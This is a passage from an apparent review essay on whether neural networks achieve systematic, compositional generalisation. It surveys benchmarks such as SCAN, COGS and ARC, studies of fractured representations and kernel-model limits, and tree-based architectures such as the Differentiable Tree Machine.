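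| Level | Training sentences | Test sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | John loves Mary. Jim loves John. Mary loves Jim. | Mary loves John. |
| Quasi | Jane saw Tom. Mary saw Jane. Bob knows that Jane saw Mary. | Bob knows that Mary saw Tom. |
| Strong | Jane saw Tom. Mary saw Jane. Jane saw Mary. | Tom saw Mary. |

In the weak test, every word has already occurred during training in the position it takes in the test sentence. In the quasi-systematic test, the word "Tom" appears in an embedded clause for the first time, but it occurred during training as the object of a simple sentence. In the strong test, "Tom" is the subject, although it occurred during training only as an object.

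Strong tests, which put words in roles they never had in training, reveal the most about a network's representations. A network that reuses the same word and role vectors across combinations could represent "Tom" as a subject even if "Tom" was never a subject in training, but a network with an unrelated vector for each word-role pair could not.

Hadley argued that people reach the strong level. His example is a child at the zoo whose mother points and says "this is an otter". The child may soon say that this otter is chasing the other one, although she has never heard "otter" as the subject of a sentence.

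By this standard, a high score can be weak evidence of systematic representations. Hadley discussed a network that St. John and McClelland trained on 1,750 of the 2,000 sentences in a small artificial language. It interpreted 97% of the other 250 correctly. But each noun was the subject of 200 of the 2,000 sentences. If the researchers chose the 250 test sentences at random, it is extremely unlikely that these included all 200 sentences with a given noun as subject. The test was weak because the network had almost certainly met every noun in every position during training. The same is true of Chalmers's test with passive sentences.

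Weak systematicity is also roughly what current theory covers. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes several recent accounts of when networks handle new combinations. These accounts require the training data to include each component in each position and sufficiently varied combinations.

### SCAN and COGS

In SCAN, a dataset Lake and Baroni released in 2018, a network translates commands into actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes two left turns, a jump and three steps. The dataset contains all 20,910 commands that a small grammar can form from 13 words.

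Vegner and colleagues explain that the test's difficulty depends on how researchers divide these commands between training and testing. A random division probably tests only weak systematicity, because even with 98% of the commands withheld, each test command without an "and" appeared in the training data about eight times on average. A harder division trains the model on "run" only as a command by itself, along with phrases such as "look twice and jump", and then tests it on "run twice and jump".

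COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen released in 2020, uses English-like sentences that a network must translate into logical formulas. Some nouns appear only as subjects in training and only as objects in the test. Some test sentences also have new structures. A network might train on "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where "on the plate" describes the object, and then have to interpret "The cake on the table burned", where "on the table" describes the subject. Vegner and colleagues classify all these tests as strong.

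Networks trained from scratch often failed such tests. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* concludes from this work that new architectures alone did not solve the problem, because training on perfectly systematic data did not produce systematic generalisation.

However, scores on SCAN and COGS don't clearly show what a network's representations are like. Vegner and colleagues cite evidence that simple modelling tricks can produce good scores on SCAN without any structured representations. On COGS, the answer format caused some of the failures. A revised version, ReCOGS, removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and changed the variable numbering, without changing what the formulas mean. The same kinds of model then did much better on new structures.

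### Learning from many small grammars

Lake and Baroni reported much better results in 2023 with meta-learning for compositionality, which trains a network on many small artificial languages. In one language, "dax" might mean red, "lug" might mean blue, and "kiki" might swap what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" would mean blue red. The network sees a few examples from a new language and has to interpret other expressions in it, without any change to its weights.

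Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) re-examined this result in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. They trained their own transformer by the same method, giving it 14 examples from each language, and it answered 95.2% of 2,000 new queries correctly. The queries came from 200 new grammars, but only one grammar contained a rule form absent from training, and 178 used a set of rule forms that had already occurred together in training. The benchmark therefore mainly tested whether the network could attach new words and colours to familiar patterns.

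Accuracy also varied widely by type of query. The network answered more than 99% of queries correctly when they involved no function word such as "kiki", but only 74.0% when the outermost function word could take a phrase of any length on each side.

Accuracy fell from 98.4% for two-word inputs to 64.5% for eight-word inputs, which were within the training range, and to 16.3% for nine-word inputs, which were just beyond it. If errors had accumulated at the two-word rate, accuracy on eight words would have been about 94% (0.984⁴). Lake and Baroni had said that the method should work only on languages that resemble those in training. That caveat applies to the failure at nine words but not to the decline before it.

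Willkomm and colleagues then compared two ways of making a rule unfamiliar. When they combined a familiar left side and a familiar right side that had never been paired in training, accuracy was 95%, almost the same as for familiar rules. But when they changed a property that all the training grammars shared, such as where the function word stands or how many phrases it takes, accuracy dropped to between 13% and 45%. The network had seen the same number of examples of each kind of rule.

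In another test, the examples jointly implied that "dax" meant blue yellow, although every basic word in training had meant a single colour. The network reproduced all the examples, including longer phrases that contained "dax", but gave only one colour when the query was "dax" alone, so no single grammar fits all its answers.

The most important failure involved two familiar rules, one that joined two phrases in reverse order and one that kept their order. The examples showed both rules and how to combine them, and the network could reproduce every example. It also correctly answered every query that used the reversing rule three times. But it got no queries right when the rules alternated as reverse, keep, reverse, and only 2.6% right when they alternated as keep, reverse, keep.

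To test whether the network could handle the separate steps, the researchers posed the inner part of each query by itself and the outer step with the correct inner result filled in. The network answered both correctly 98.8% of the time for the first pattern and 100% for the second. On about 80% of the full queries of the first pattern, it answered as if all three steps were reversals. One of Lake and Baroni's own networks failed in the same way.

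These results count against the idea that meta-learning, the kind of method that could have contradicted Fodor and Pylyshyn, reliably produces systematic behaviour. They are weaker evidence about representations, because Willkomm and colleagues did not examine the networks' activations. A network could represent both rules uniformly and still make mistakes when it has to use the output of one as the input to the other. Nobody yet knows how people would do on the same queries.

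Held-out examples can miss difficult combinations in other ways. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) point out in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* that commands in SCAN already specify which actions to take and in what order. The researchers trained small transformers to find a series of moves that turns one grid of digits into another. The largest solved 79.6% of randomly generated held-out puzzles, but only 55.3% of puzzles designed so that the moves interact, for instance by partly cancelling one another. When they limited these interactions, or supplied all but the last move, the success rate rose to about the same level as on the random puzzles.

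### Comparing answers with internal states

Two studies from 2026 tested language models' behaviour and examined the same models' internals. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) studied sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". A model had to find either the negating word, "not", or its scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. The models were GPT-J-6B and the more recent Qwen3-4B, both small by current standards.

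After ten examples, Qwen3-4B found the negating word 64.3% of the time. Its accuracy on scope varied widely with the answer format, from 76.0% when it copied out the words in scope to 32.6% when it gave only the last of them and 0% when it had to mark each word piece with a 0 or a 1. A model could represent scope correctly and still fail to learn an awkward answer format from ten examples.

Yanaka and Yamamoto extracted function vectors from the models. A function vector is a pattern of activation that summarises a task shown in examples. Adding it to the activations for a new sentence can make a model perform the task without examples. They tested this only on sentences that the model had already answered correctly when given examples. The vectors for finding the negating word worked up to about 90% of the time in GPT-J-6B and 80% in Qwen3-4B, while those for finding the scope worked between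 0% and 50% of the time.

The models may therefore lack a uniform representation of the scope task. But a single vector may also work poorly for a task whose answer is several words long. Function vectors represent what to do with a sentence rather than its parts, so even a perfect result would not show that "cat" contributes the same vector to "The cat didn't chase the dog" and "The dog didn't chase the cat".

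Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested twelve models from four families on three kinds of inference:

- A runner who set a new record set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief.
- A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- A trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat is not.

The models' scores varied widely. On the first task, the smallest Gemma 2 model scored 78.5 out of 100 before it was trained to follow instructions and 29.6 afterwards. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones. Even so, the information needed for the right answers was detectable above chance in every model's activations. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably form compositional representations but don't reliably use them.

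The evidence for both halves of this conclusion is limited. Three of the models scored exactly 78.49 on the first task, which suggests that they gave the same answer to nearly every question. If so, a later fall in the score could reflect a change in the model's default answer rather than a loss of ability. For the internal evidence, the researchers trained probes to predict the correct inference, so the probes may have learned some of the task themselves. The researchers also did not edit the activations to test whether the models used what the probes detected.

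### New combinations in current models

The failures of small networks are weak evidence about the largest current models, which have made rapid progress on unfamiliar puzzles. In ARC-AGI-2, a system has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the benchmark's annual competition scored 91.25% in 2026, up from 24.03% the year before. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

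Scores on these games depend heavily on the software that connects a model to them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. With a different setup, it scored 99.9%, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did poorly on the same games even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this gap in performance to the test software. The score tripled when the software retained the model's earlier reasoning and compacted long histories.

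### Why correct answers don't settle the question

A model that proves an open theorem must have combined familiar ideas in a new way, because there was no written proof for it to repeat. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* makes a similar point about everyday use, where language models combine concepts that are unlikely to have occurred together in training, as in a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes.

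But we can't tell from this kind of novelty which of Hadley's levels a model has reached. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, point out that a pretrained model may already have seen the combinations that a test treats as new. Even if a proof is new, we would need to know whether each type of step had already occurred in a similar position in the training data. Vegner and colleagues raise a related problem with the ARC puzzles, which may require strong systematicity. There is no objective way to tell, because nobody has systematically described how the designers constructed them.

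Some of the combining also happens outside the network. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Its language model writes programs, runs them and revises its answers. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, it records confirmed rules and reusable programs in files. A programming language is a designed symbol system, so a rule written as a program can apply uniformly even if the model's activations don't represent it uniformly. The model still has to write a suitable program, but it doesn't have to hold every step in its activations. A long written proof can help a model in the same way.

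Xu and colleagues found a clear case of correct answers without a compositional rule. They gave models all 16 examples of a code in which each of four letters determined four cells of a grid, and asked for a program that reproduced the code. A program that treated each letter separately needed a table of size 40, while one that stored every example needed 320. When each letter controlled one row, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote programs with an average table size of 47. When each letter controlled four scattered cells, the average was 318. These larger programs made almost no errors, but they were essentially lookup tables. The outputs of both kinds of program would look equally good in an ordinary test. However, o3-mini dates from early 2025, and a program it writes is not a direct record of its activations.

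Tests can also miss incoherence because they stay close to familiar cases. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer that learned to predict taxi routes through Manhattan. Its predictions were excellent, but the map they implied included streets that don't exist. When researchers forced it to take detours, it produced far fewer valid routes.

One could object that this sets a higher standard for networks than for people. Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred the structure of human thought from what people can say and understand, not from recordings of the brain. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* argues that networks now perform comparably when judged by the same evidence. It takes this to show that such behaviour is weaker evidence for symbols in human minds than people used to think, rather than that networks must contain classical symbols, and if that is right, behaviour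 can't settle the question for people or networks.

### Why wrong answers don't settle it either

Larger models also fail on some recombined problems. In *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026) started with exam questions with one correct statement out of four. They asked models to select every true option from a list of logical combinations of those statements. For example, if only statement I is true, then "I or III" and "not II" are both true.

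GPT-5.4 scored 57.5% on difficult questions in the original format and 31.7% on the recombined ones. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 56.8% to 26.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 59.5% to 23.3%. Thirty human volunteers scored 84.0% and 79.5%. The volunteers' scores aren't directly comparable with the models' because the software chose questions to suit each model's ability, while the volunteers answered a fixed set. These models predate GPT-6 Astra.

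In 58.3% of their responses to recombined questions, the models combined the statements correctly in their written reasoning but selected only one or two of the correct options they had identified. Liu and colleagues attribute this to training on questions with a single answer.

Other failures depend on how much a model has to deal with at once. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, completed 97% of web tasks made from three familiar components but only 46% of those made from eight. With a method the paper introduces, it completed 88% of the longer tasks. The model could therefore do more with those components than its low score suggested, though the improvement doesn't show how the model represented them.

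## Why would training produce partial or fractured concepts?

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. Two networks with the same outputs have the same loss, even if they work differently inside. A low loss therefore does not determine how a network represents concepts.

Suppose a network has to draw a face with two identical eyes. It receives a point's horizontal position x, with the middle of the face at 0. One solution computes the distance from the middle, |x|, and draws an eye wherever that distance is 3. Another draws one eye at x = 3 and a second at x = −3. The pictures are identical, but the first network has a single representation of an eye and the second has two separate ones. Changing the 3 in the first network moves both eyes symmetrically, while changing either position in the second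 moves only one eye.

Testing a network on new combinations rules out some unsystematic solutions, but not all of them. In *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) trained networks to move or rotate coloured shapes, using four of the eight combinations of shape, colour and action. One network with a built-in bias that suited the task was almost perfect on the other four, but its last hidden layer, which they had designed to be readable, didn't contain reusable representations of the parts.

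### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and picked the ones they liked. Each picture was drawn by its own small network, and the site produced the next set by mutating and combining the networks behind the chosen pictures. Over many rounds, visitors with no fixed goal arrived at skulls, butterflies and apples.

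A Picbreeder network takes the coordinates of one pixel and outputs its colour. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture, and plotting one hidden unit's activity at every pixel shows what that unit computes.

Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved skull network as an ordinary layered network that does the same computation. They then gave a copy of this network random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to lower the loss. After 100,000 steps, the copy produced a skull that looked the same as the original. With the right weights, the copy could have reproduced the evolved solution exactly, but training found a different solution.

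In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. Different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, none of the 12 layers before the output represents the two sides symmetrically, and many units show fine, irregular patterns that don't resemble any part of a skull.

The researchers also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another closed one eye. In an evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, changing a weight usually distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. In the trained apple network, a weight that changed the apple's size also changed its stem.

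Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because one concept, such as the pattern on both sides of the skull, is split into separate pieces. It is entangled because concepts that should be independent, such as the apple's size and its stem, affect each other.

This disorder could come from looking at single units, since an orderly code can be spread across many of them. Redrawing each layer along its main directions of variation, however, made the trained network look only slightly more orderly. Varying weights along random directions gave the same contrast between the two networks, as did training a network with a more standard type of unit. The choice of units is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, although orderliness is still judged largely by eye.

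Both networks draw only one picture, and the trained one saw every pixel of it during training. It never had to handle a new combination, so the experiment doesn't show that fracture makes a network fail on new combinations.

### Does the same thing happen in language models?

Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that their findings extend to language models. Some of their evidence is behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but said that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese made 10 animals. This suggests it had separate procedures for adding different things. GPT-4 answered both questions correctly. Its procedures may have merged into one, or it may have learned enough separate ones to cover both cases.

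Studies of networks' internals provide more direct evidence. An analysis cited by Kumar and colleagues found that a network trained on the board game Othello had learned rules that applied only to particular squares, such as one for what to do when A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied. Another study found that Anthropic's Claude added 36 and 59 partly by using approximate values for the two numbers. But the Othello network also encoded the state of the whole board, so a network can apply fragmented rules to a fairly regular representation.

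### Objective, history or wiring?

The skull's evolutionary history suggests one cause of the difference. Symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps of its ancestry, long before anything looked like a skull, and later networks inherited it. Gradient descent, by contrast, trained the network directly on the finished picture. Kumar and colleagues speculate that language models face a similar problem when trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Calculus requires some arithmetic, so a model that hasn't yet learned general arithmetic may develop a separate version of it for calculus.

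The fixed objective may matter more than the learning algorithm. In a 2011 experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite, Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with existing Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. Gradient descent can produce more orderly units if the objective rewards them, as Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) found in *Are UFOs Real?* with a network that drew a butterfly.

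In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) point to the architecture instead. They kept the evolved network's pattern of connections, randomised its other weights and retrained it by gradient descent. Many of its hidden units became symmetric, but the network didn't recover its original organisation. In another experiment, they added or removed up to three layers. For each picture, the network scored best on their measure of compositionality at a particular depth, and the score fell quickly with more or fewer layers.

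That measure is the share of nonzero weights that can change slightly without making the object unrecognisable to a vision-language model. It captures some of the difference between the two skulls, but it also counts weights that have almost no effect on the picture.

Do and colleagues also argue that compositional solutions are a tiny share of all the solutions with low loss. They count a solution as compositional if each unit draws on only a few others. For a task with P parts and a network with L layers of W units, the share is at most

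W! / ((W − P)! × W^(P(L−1)))

With three parts and three layers, this gives 720/1,000,000, or about 7 in 10,000, when each layer has 10 units, and about one in a million when each has 100. The researchers say that extra width lowers this figure in any network with at least two layers, but for two layers their formula gives a higher figure with 100 units (0.97) than with 10 (0.72).

The formula also assumes picking a low-loss solution at random, which gradient descent doesn't do. Do and colleagues themselves argue that training favours solutions whose loss changes little when the weights change, and that compositional solutions tend to be of this kind. Training could therefore often produce compositional solutions even if they are rare among low-loss solutions.

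### Regular only where there was data

McCoy and colleagues found shared codes for words and roles in many networks, yet networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often make mistakes when it is an object. The fractured skull example can't explain why networks with these codes would fail on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a representation could be compositional for the combinations in the training data and arbitrary for the rest.

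One example is word2vec, an early system that learns one vector for each word. It is a lookup table, so nothing in its design relates one word's vector to another's. Suppose training produces (5, 1) for "king", (1, 1) for "man" and (1, 3) for "woman". King minus man plus woman is (5, 3), and if "queen" occurs in the training text, its vector may end up close to that. If "queen" never occurs, its vector stays wherever it started, perhaps at (−2, 0.4), even if the rest of the table is perfectly regular.

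A network that learned its code for each word-role pair this way would still pass McCoy and colleagues' test with missing pairs, because the network itself had trained on those pairs. But the networks they studied aren't simple lookup tables. A transformer uses the same weights to process "hedgehog" in every position, so what it learns from other objects could shape its code for "hedgehog" as object. McCoy and colleagues present the argument as a possibility and leave testing it on such networks to future work.

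### Adding up familiar parts

A network can also fail on new combinations even when it represents all of them in a regular way. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) proves this for kernel models, which have a fixed internal representation and learn only how to read answers from it. The proof assumes an ideal representation, in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. For example, a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square.

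For inputs with two components, the model's answer to a training example is the sum of a value for the first component, a value for the second and a value for the pair. For a new combination, the model has no value for the pair, so it can only add the values for the two components. For inputs with three or more components, it can also use values for any smaller combinations that occurred in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity.

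Suppose blue is worth 7 points, a square is worth 7 points, and red and circles are worth nothing. The model trains on three of the four combinations, and its representation has one equally strong unit for each colour, each shape and each pair. Gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero then arrives at these values:

| Input | Colour | Shape | Pair | Model's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
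| Red circle | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Red square | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Blue circle | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Blue square (new) | 3 | 3 | none | 6 | 14 |

Giving 7 to blue, 7 to squares and 0 to everything else would fit the training examples just as well and would also get the blue square right. But in this setting, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is 42 for the values in the table and 98 for the 7-and-7 solution. The model therefore stores part of each answer in the pairs, which doesn't help with a new combination. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak.

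More varied training data reduces the leak. In one addition task, the model saw every pair that contained a particular number, and its answers to new pairs were two-thirds of the correct sums. By the paper's formula, its answers would rise to 89% of the correct sums if training covered every pair containing any of four numbers.

These models can't learn some other tasks even without a leak. A kernel model can learn from "A is greater than B" and "B is greater than C" that A is greater than C, because it can give each item a score and compare the scores. It can't learn from "A is equivalent to B" and "B is equivalent to C" that A is equivalent to C, because equivalence can't be expressed as a sum of one value for each item.

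The theory also predicted much of the behaviour of ordinary image networks, which do change their representations during training. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained several types of network to add the values of two pictured items, and the networks' answers for new pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor. In another task, a context signal determined which of two features gave the answer. In the hardest version, the context alone predicted two-thirds of the training answers, and the networks did worse than chance on combinations withheld from training.

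Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test language models, which may learn in ways that avoid these limits. But their theory shows that a model can answer unsystematically without having a fractured representation. The model in the table represents blue and squares uniformly and still gets the blue square wrong.

### How often the data repeats a fact

Combinations that do occur in training can occur a few times or many thousands. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied how this frequency affects the way models represent 25 kinds of fact, such as the capitals of countries. For each kind, they looked for a single linear transformation that turns the model's activation for the subject (France) into its activation for the answer (Paris). If one transformation works for all countries, the model treats them alike in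 this respect. If none does, the model may handle different countries differently.

They tested each transformation by using it to edit the subject's activation so that the model would give another subject's answer. The success rate of these edits correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with how often the subjects and answers appeared together in the training text, and less strongly with how often the subjects (0.66) or the answers (0.59) appeared overall.

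The edits worked more than 90% of the time once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. It didn't matter whether a model reached its threshold early or late in training. Some rarer relations also had good transformations, so the thresholds aren't strict requirements.

These results fit the idea that networks learn shared rules where data is plentiful and piecemeal ones elsewhere. However, Merullo and colleagues measured a correlation and did not vary the frequencies. Common relations may also be simpler, and the model could represent rarer ones uniformly but nonlinearly, which this method can't detect.

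### Transformers that separate independent parts

If training usually produced fractured representations, it should do so even when the data has independent parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Transformers learn factored representations*, using data from five hidden processes that ran side by side. At each step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. The researchers replaced each combination of five symbols with a single arbitrary number, giving 3³ × 4² = 432 possible tokens. They trained a small transformer on only these tokens to predict the next one.

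To predict well, the network has to keep track of which state each process is probably in. Suppose there were only two processes, each with three possible states. Tracking the probabilities of all nine joint states takes eight numbers, because the ninth follows from the others. Tracking each process separately takes 2 + 2 = 4. For the five processes in the experiment, the joint description takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the separate one takes 10.

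After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations. A joint representation would have needed 135. Each process also had its own region of about two dimensions, nearly at right angles to the others. The main model's activations had only 120 numbers, too few for the full joint representation. But the results were similar with 480 numbers, which left plenty of room, and when some processes depended on the outputs of others.

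Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell whether a given token carries information about all five processes or none. This links the processes, so tracking them separately loses information. The transformers still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With more noise, they gradually used extra dimensions later in training and made better predictions. They conclude that transformers are biased towards representing the parts separately, even when this makes their predictions somewhat less accurate.

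This result counts against the view that gradient descent generally produces fractured representations, but it doesn't refute Kumar and colleagues. Shai and colleagues measured the dimensions that activations occupy, whereas the skull comparison mostly concerned individual units and weights. A transformer could keep five processes in separate regions and still update them with tangled weights. The token sequences also came from independent parts, while the skull was a single picture.

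The experiment is also limited as evidence of systematicity. The models were small and the data artificial, although Shai and colleagues think the result plausibly extends to larger models. Each process has its own symbols, so the experiment has no equivalent of moving "Mary" from object to subject in a sentence. The researchers also didn't withhold any combinations of symbols from training.

That last limit means McCoy and colleagues' argument could still hold. The transformer's first layer is a lookup table with a separate vector for each of the 432 tokens, and training arranged these vectors according to the hidden symbols. If a token had never appeared in the input, training would not have moved its vector into the right place.

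### What each explanation predicts

These explanations attribute partial or fractured concepts to the objective, the data or the architecture. They predict different results when researchers change one of these factors and hold the others fixed.

| Cause | Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The loss rewards correct outputs, not shared parts | Rewarding regularity gives more orderly units for the same output |
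| Data | Training shapes only the combinations it includes | Activations for a withheld combination don't fit the code for the others |
| Data | The model stores part of each answer in familiar pairs | Covering more combinations reduces errors on new ones, even if the representation stays the same |
| Data | Shared rules need enough examples | Adding examples of a rare relation produces a single transformation for it |
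| Architecture | Only some depths and wirings lead to shared parts | Changing the depth or wiring changes the organisation, even with the same picture and loss |
| Architecture and data | Transformers tend to separate independent parts | Independent parts get separate regions, even when a joint code would fit |

The causes can combine. The kernel model's error, for example, depends on the missing blue square, how strongly the representation encodes pairs, and the preference for small weights.

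The lookup-table argument and the kernel theory lead to opposite predictions about the activations of a network that fails on "hedgehog" as an object. To test them, researchers could train a network without sentences that use "hedgehog" as an object, fit a tensor product code to its activations for other sentences, and use the code to predict its activations for a missing sentence. If the prediction is wrong, the network has no uniform representation of "hedgehog" across roles. If the prediction is right but the network still gives the wrong answer, the failure comes from how later layers use the representation.

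## Does building structure in make systematicity dependable?

If training only sometimes produces shared vectors for words and roles, an obvious remedy is to build the structure in. Researchers have tried this in three places, and each design still depends partly on training.

| Where the structure goes | What the builder fixes | What training decides |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | How the network stores trees and takes them apart | Which operations to apply, and to which trees |
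| Concepts | A layer with one unit for each named concept | What information each unit carries |
| Training objective | A penalty for irregular activations | Whether the activations become regular, and in what way |

### Computing with trees

*Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization* (Soulos, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Differentiable Tree Machine, a network that stores a sentence as a tree in a tensor product code, with one role vector for each position in the tree. The network rearranges these trees with linear operations that Smolensky described. "Left" and "right" extract a branch, and "cons", named after a Lisp command, joins two trees under a new root. The researchers calculate the matrices for these operations before training and never change them.

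*Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (Soulos, Conklin and colleagues, 2024) presents a later version that does the same by numbering the positions, which is easier to follow by hand. The root is position 1, and its children are 2 and 3. The children of 2 are 4 and 6, and the children of 3 are 5 and 7. In the tree for "cats chase dogs", the sentence label S is at 1, "cats" at 2, the verb phrase label VP at 3, "chase" at 5 and "dogs" at 7.

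"Left" keeps the even positions and halves their numbers. "Right" keeps the odd positions except 1, and halves their numbers, rounding down. "Cons" doubles the numbers in the left tree, doubles and adds one to those in the right tree, and puts a new label at position 1. Six operations turn the sentence into "dogs chase cats":

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right branch of the sentence | VP at 1, chase at 2, dogs at 3 |
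| 2 | Right branch of step 1 | dogs at 1 |
| 3 | Left branch of step 1 | chase at 1 |
| 4 | Left branch of the sentence | cats at 1 |
| 5 | Join chase and cats under VP | VP at 1, chase at 2, cats at 3 |
| 6 | Join dogs and step 5 under S | S at 1, dogs at 2, VP at 3, chase at 5, cats at 7 |

The design guarantees that the same six steps work for any two nouns. It also guarantees that they work when the object is a longer phrase, because each operation renumbers everything below a branch.

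The machine still needs a transformer layer to learn which operation to apply at each step, and to which tree in its memory. During training the layer blends several operations and trees, but by the end it puts nearly all the weight on one operation and one tree at each step, so the researchers could read the machine's steps as a program.

The tree machine was trained on 10,000 examples per task and tested on adjectives that never occurred in training, and on longer strings of adjectives that filled new positions in the tree. On three tasks that involved logical forms, it scored 100% on both tests and an ordinary transformer scored 0%. On a fourth task, extracting part of a sentence, the tree machine scored 93% to 94% and the transformer 66% to 68%.

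The result for new adjectives is probably less impressive than it looks. An ordinary transformer chooses each output word from a vocabulary, and it is never rewarded for choosing a word that doesn't occur in training. But the tree machine can just move the word's vector to a new place.

The result for new structures is more informative, because the researchers also identified what produced it. When they trained the matrices for the three operations instead of designing them, accuracy on new adjectives stayed at 99%, but accuracy on new structures fell from 100% to 35%. Two other networks in the comparison processed trees with ordinary learned layers, and neither exceeded 19% on new structures in the tasks with logical forms. The network therefore needed designed operations that treat every tree alike, as well as a designed code for trees.

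### Where the tree machine stops working

The original machine reserves space for every position a tree could have. A tree with ten levels below the root has up to 2,047 positions, and one with twenty has more than two million. The 2024 version saves memory by storing only the filled positions. A more economical way of summarising each tree for the transformer layer cut the number of trained parameters from 72 million to one million. The new version can also take ordinary sequences as input. Soulos and colleagues tested it on SCAN, the dataset of commands and actions, on translating programs from one language to another, and on GeoQuery, a set of questions in ordinary English that a model must turn into database queries. These are the best scores from five runs:

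| Test | Transformer | Sparse tree machine |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, word absent from training | 0% | 99% |
| SCAN, longer sequences | 7% | 75% |
| SCAN, familiar words in very different combinations | 2% | 3% |
| Programs, new variable name | 3% | 61% |
| GeoQuery, ordinary test questions | 88% | 73% |
| GeoQuery, withheld question patterns | 79% | 20% |

Accuracy on longer sequences depended on a parser that the researchers wrote for SCAN's outputs, and it fell from 75% to 6% without the parser. So the researchers had to supply the right structure for the data as well as a way to store it.

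The test with a new variable name resembles one that the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed to distinguish speakers who know a language's rules from those who have memorised its sentences. As Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) describe it in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, the tester introduces a new name in one sentence and checks whether the speaker understands it in others. In the program test, the training programs used only the variables x and y, and the researchers then replaced x with z. The tree machine did far better than the transformer but still failed on 39% of the programs, even though its code can put z anywhere that x can go.

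Such failures probably come from the transformer that selects the operations. It can select the right operations for familiar trees and the wrong ones for unfamiliar trees, and nothing in the design forces it to treat them alike. Soulos and colleagues acknowledge that the design encourages compositional generalisation without strictly enforcing the constraints of a symbolic program.

The newest design of this kind changes the attention mechanism, which a transformer uses to retrieve information from other positions. In *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026) store each object as a tensor product code with roles such as colour and shape. Given a query for yellow objects, the mechanism weights every object in memory by how well it matches, then reads out another role, such as shape. In one test, the researchers withheld red squares from training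 and asked for an object with one property replaced. The new mechanism made smaller errors than ordinary attention, including when two properties interacted.

However, Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz supplied the properties by hand instead of having the network extract them from images. They also compared only single layers, and say the advantage might not persist in a deeper network.

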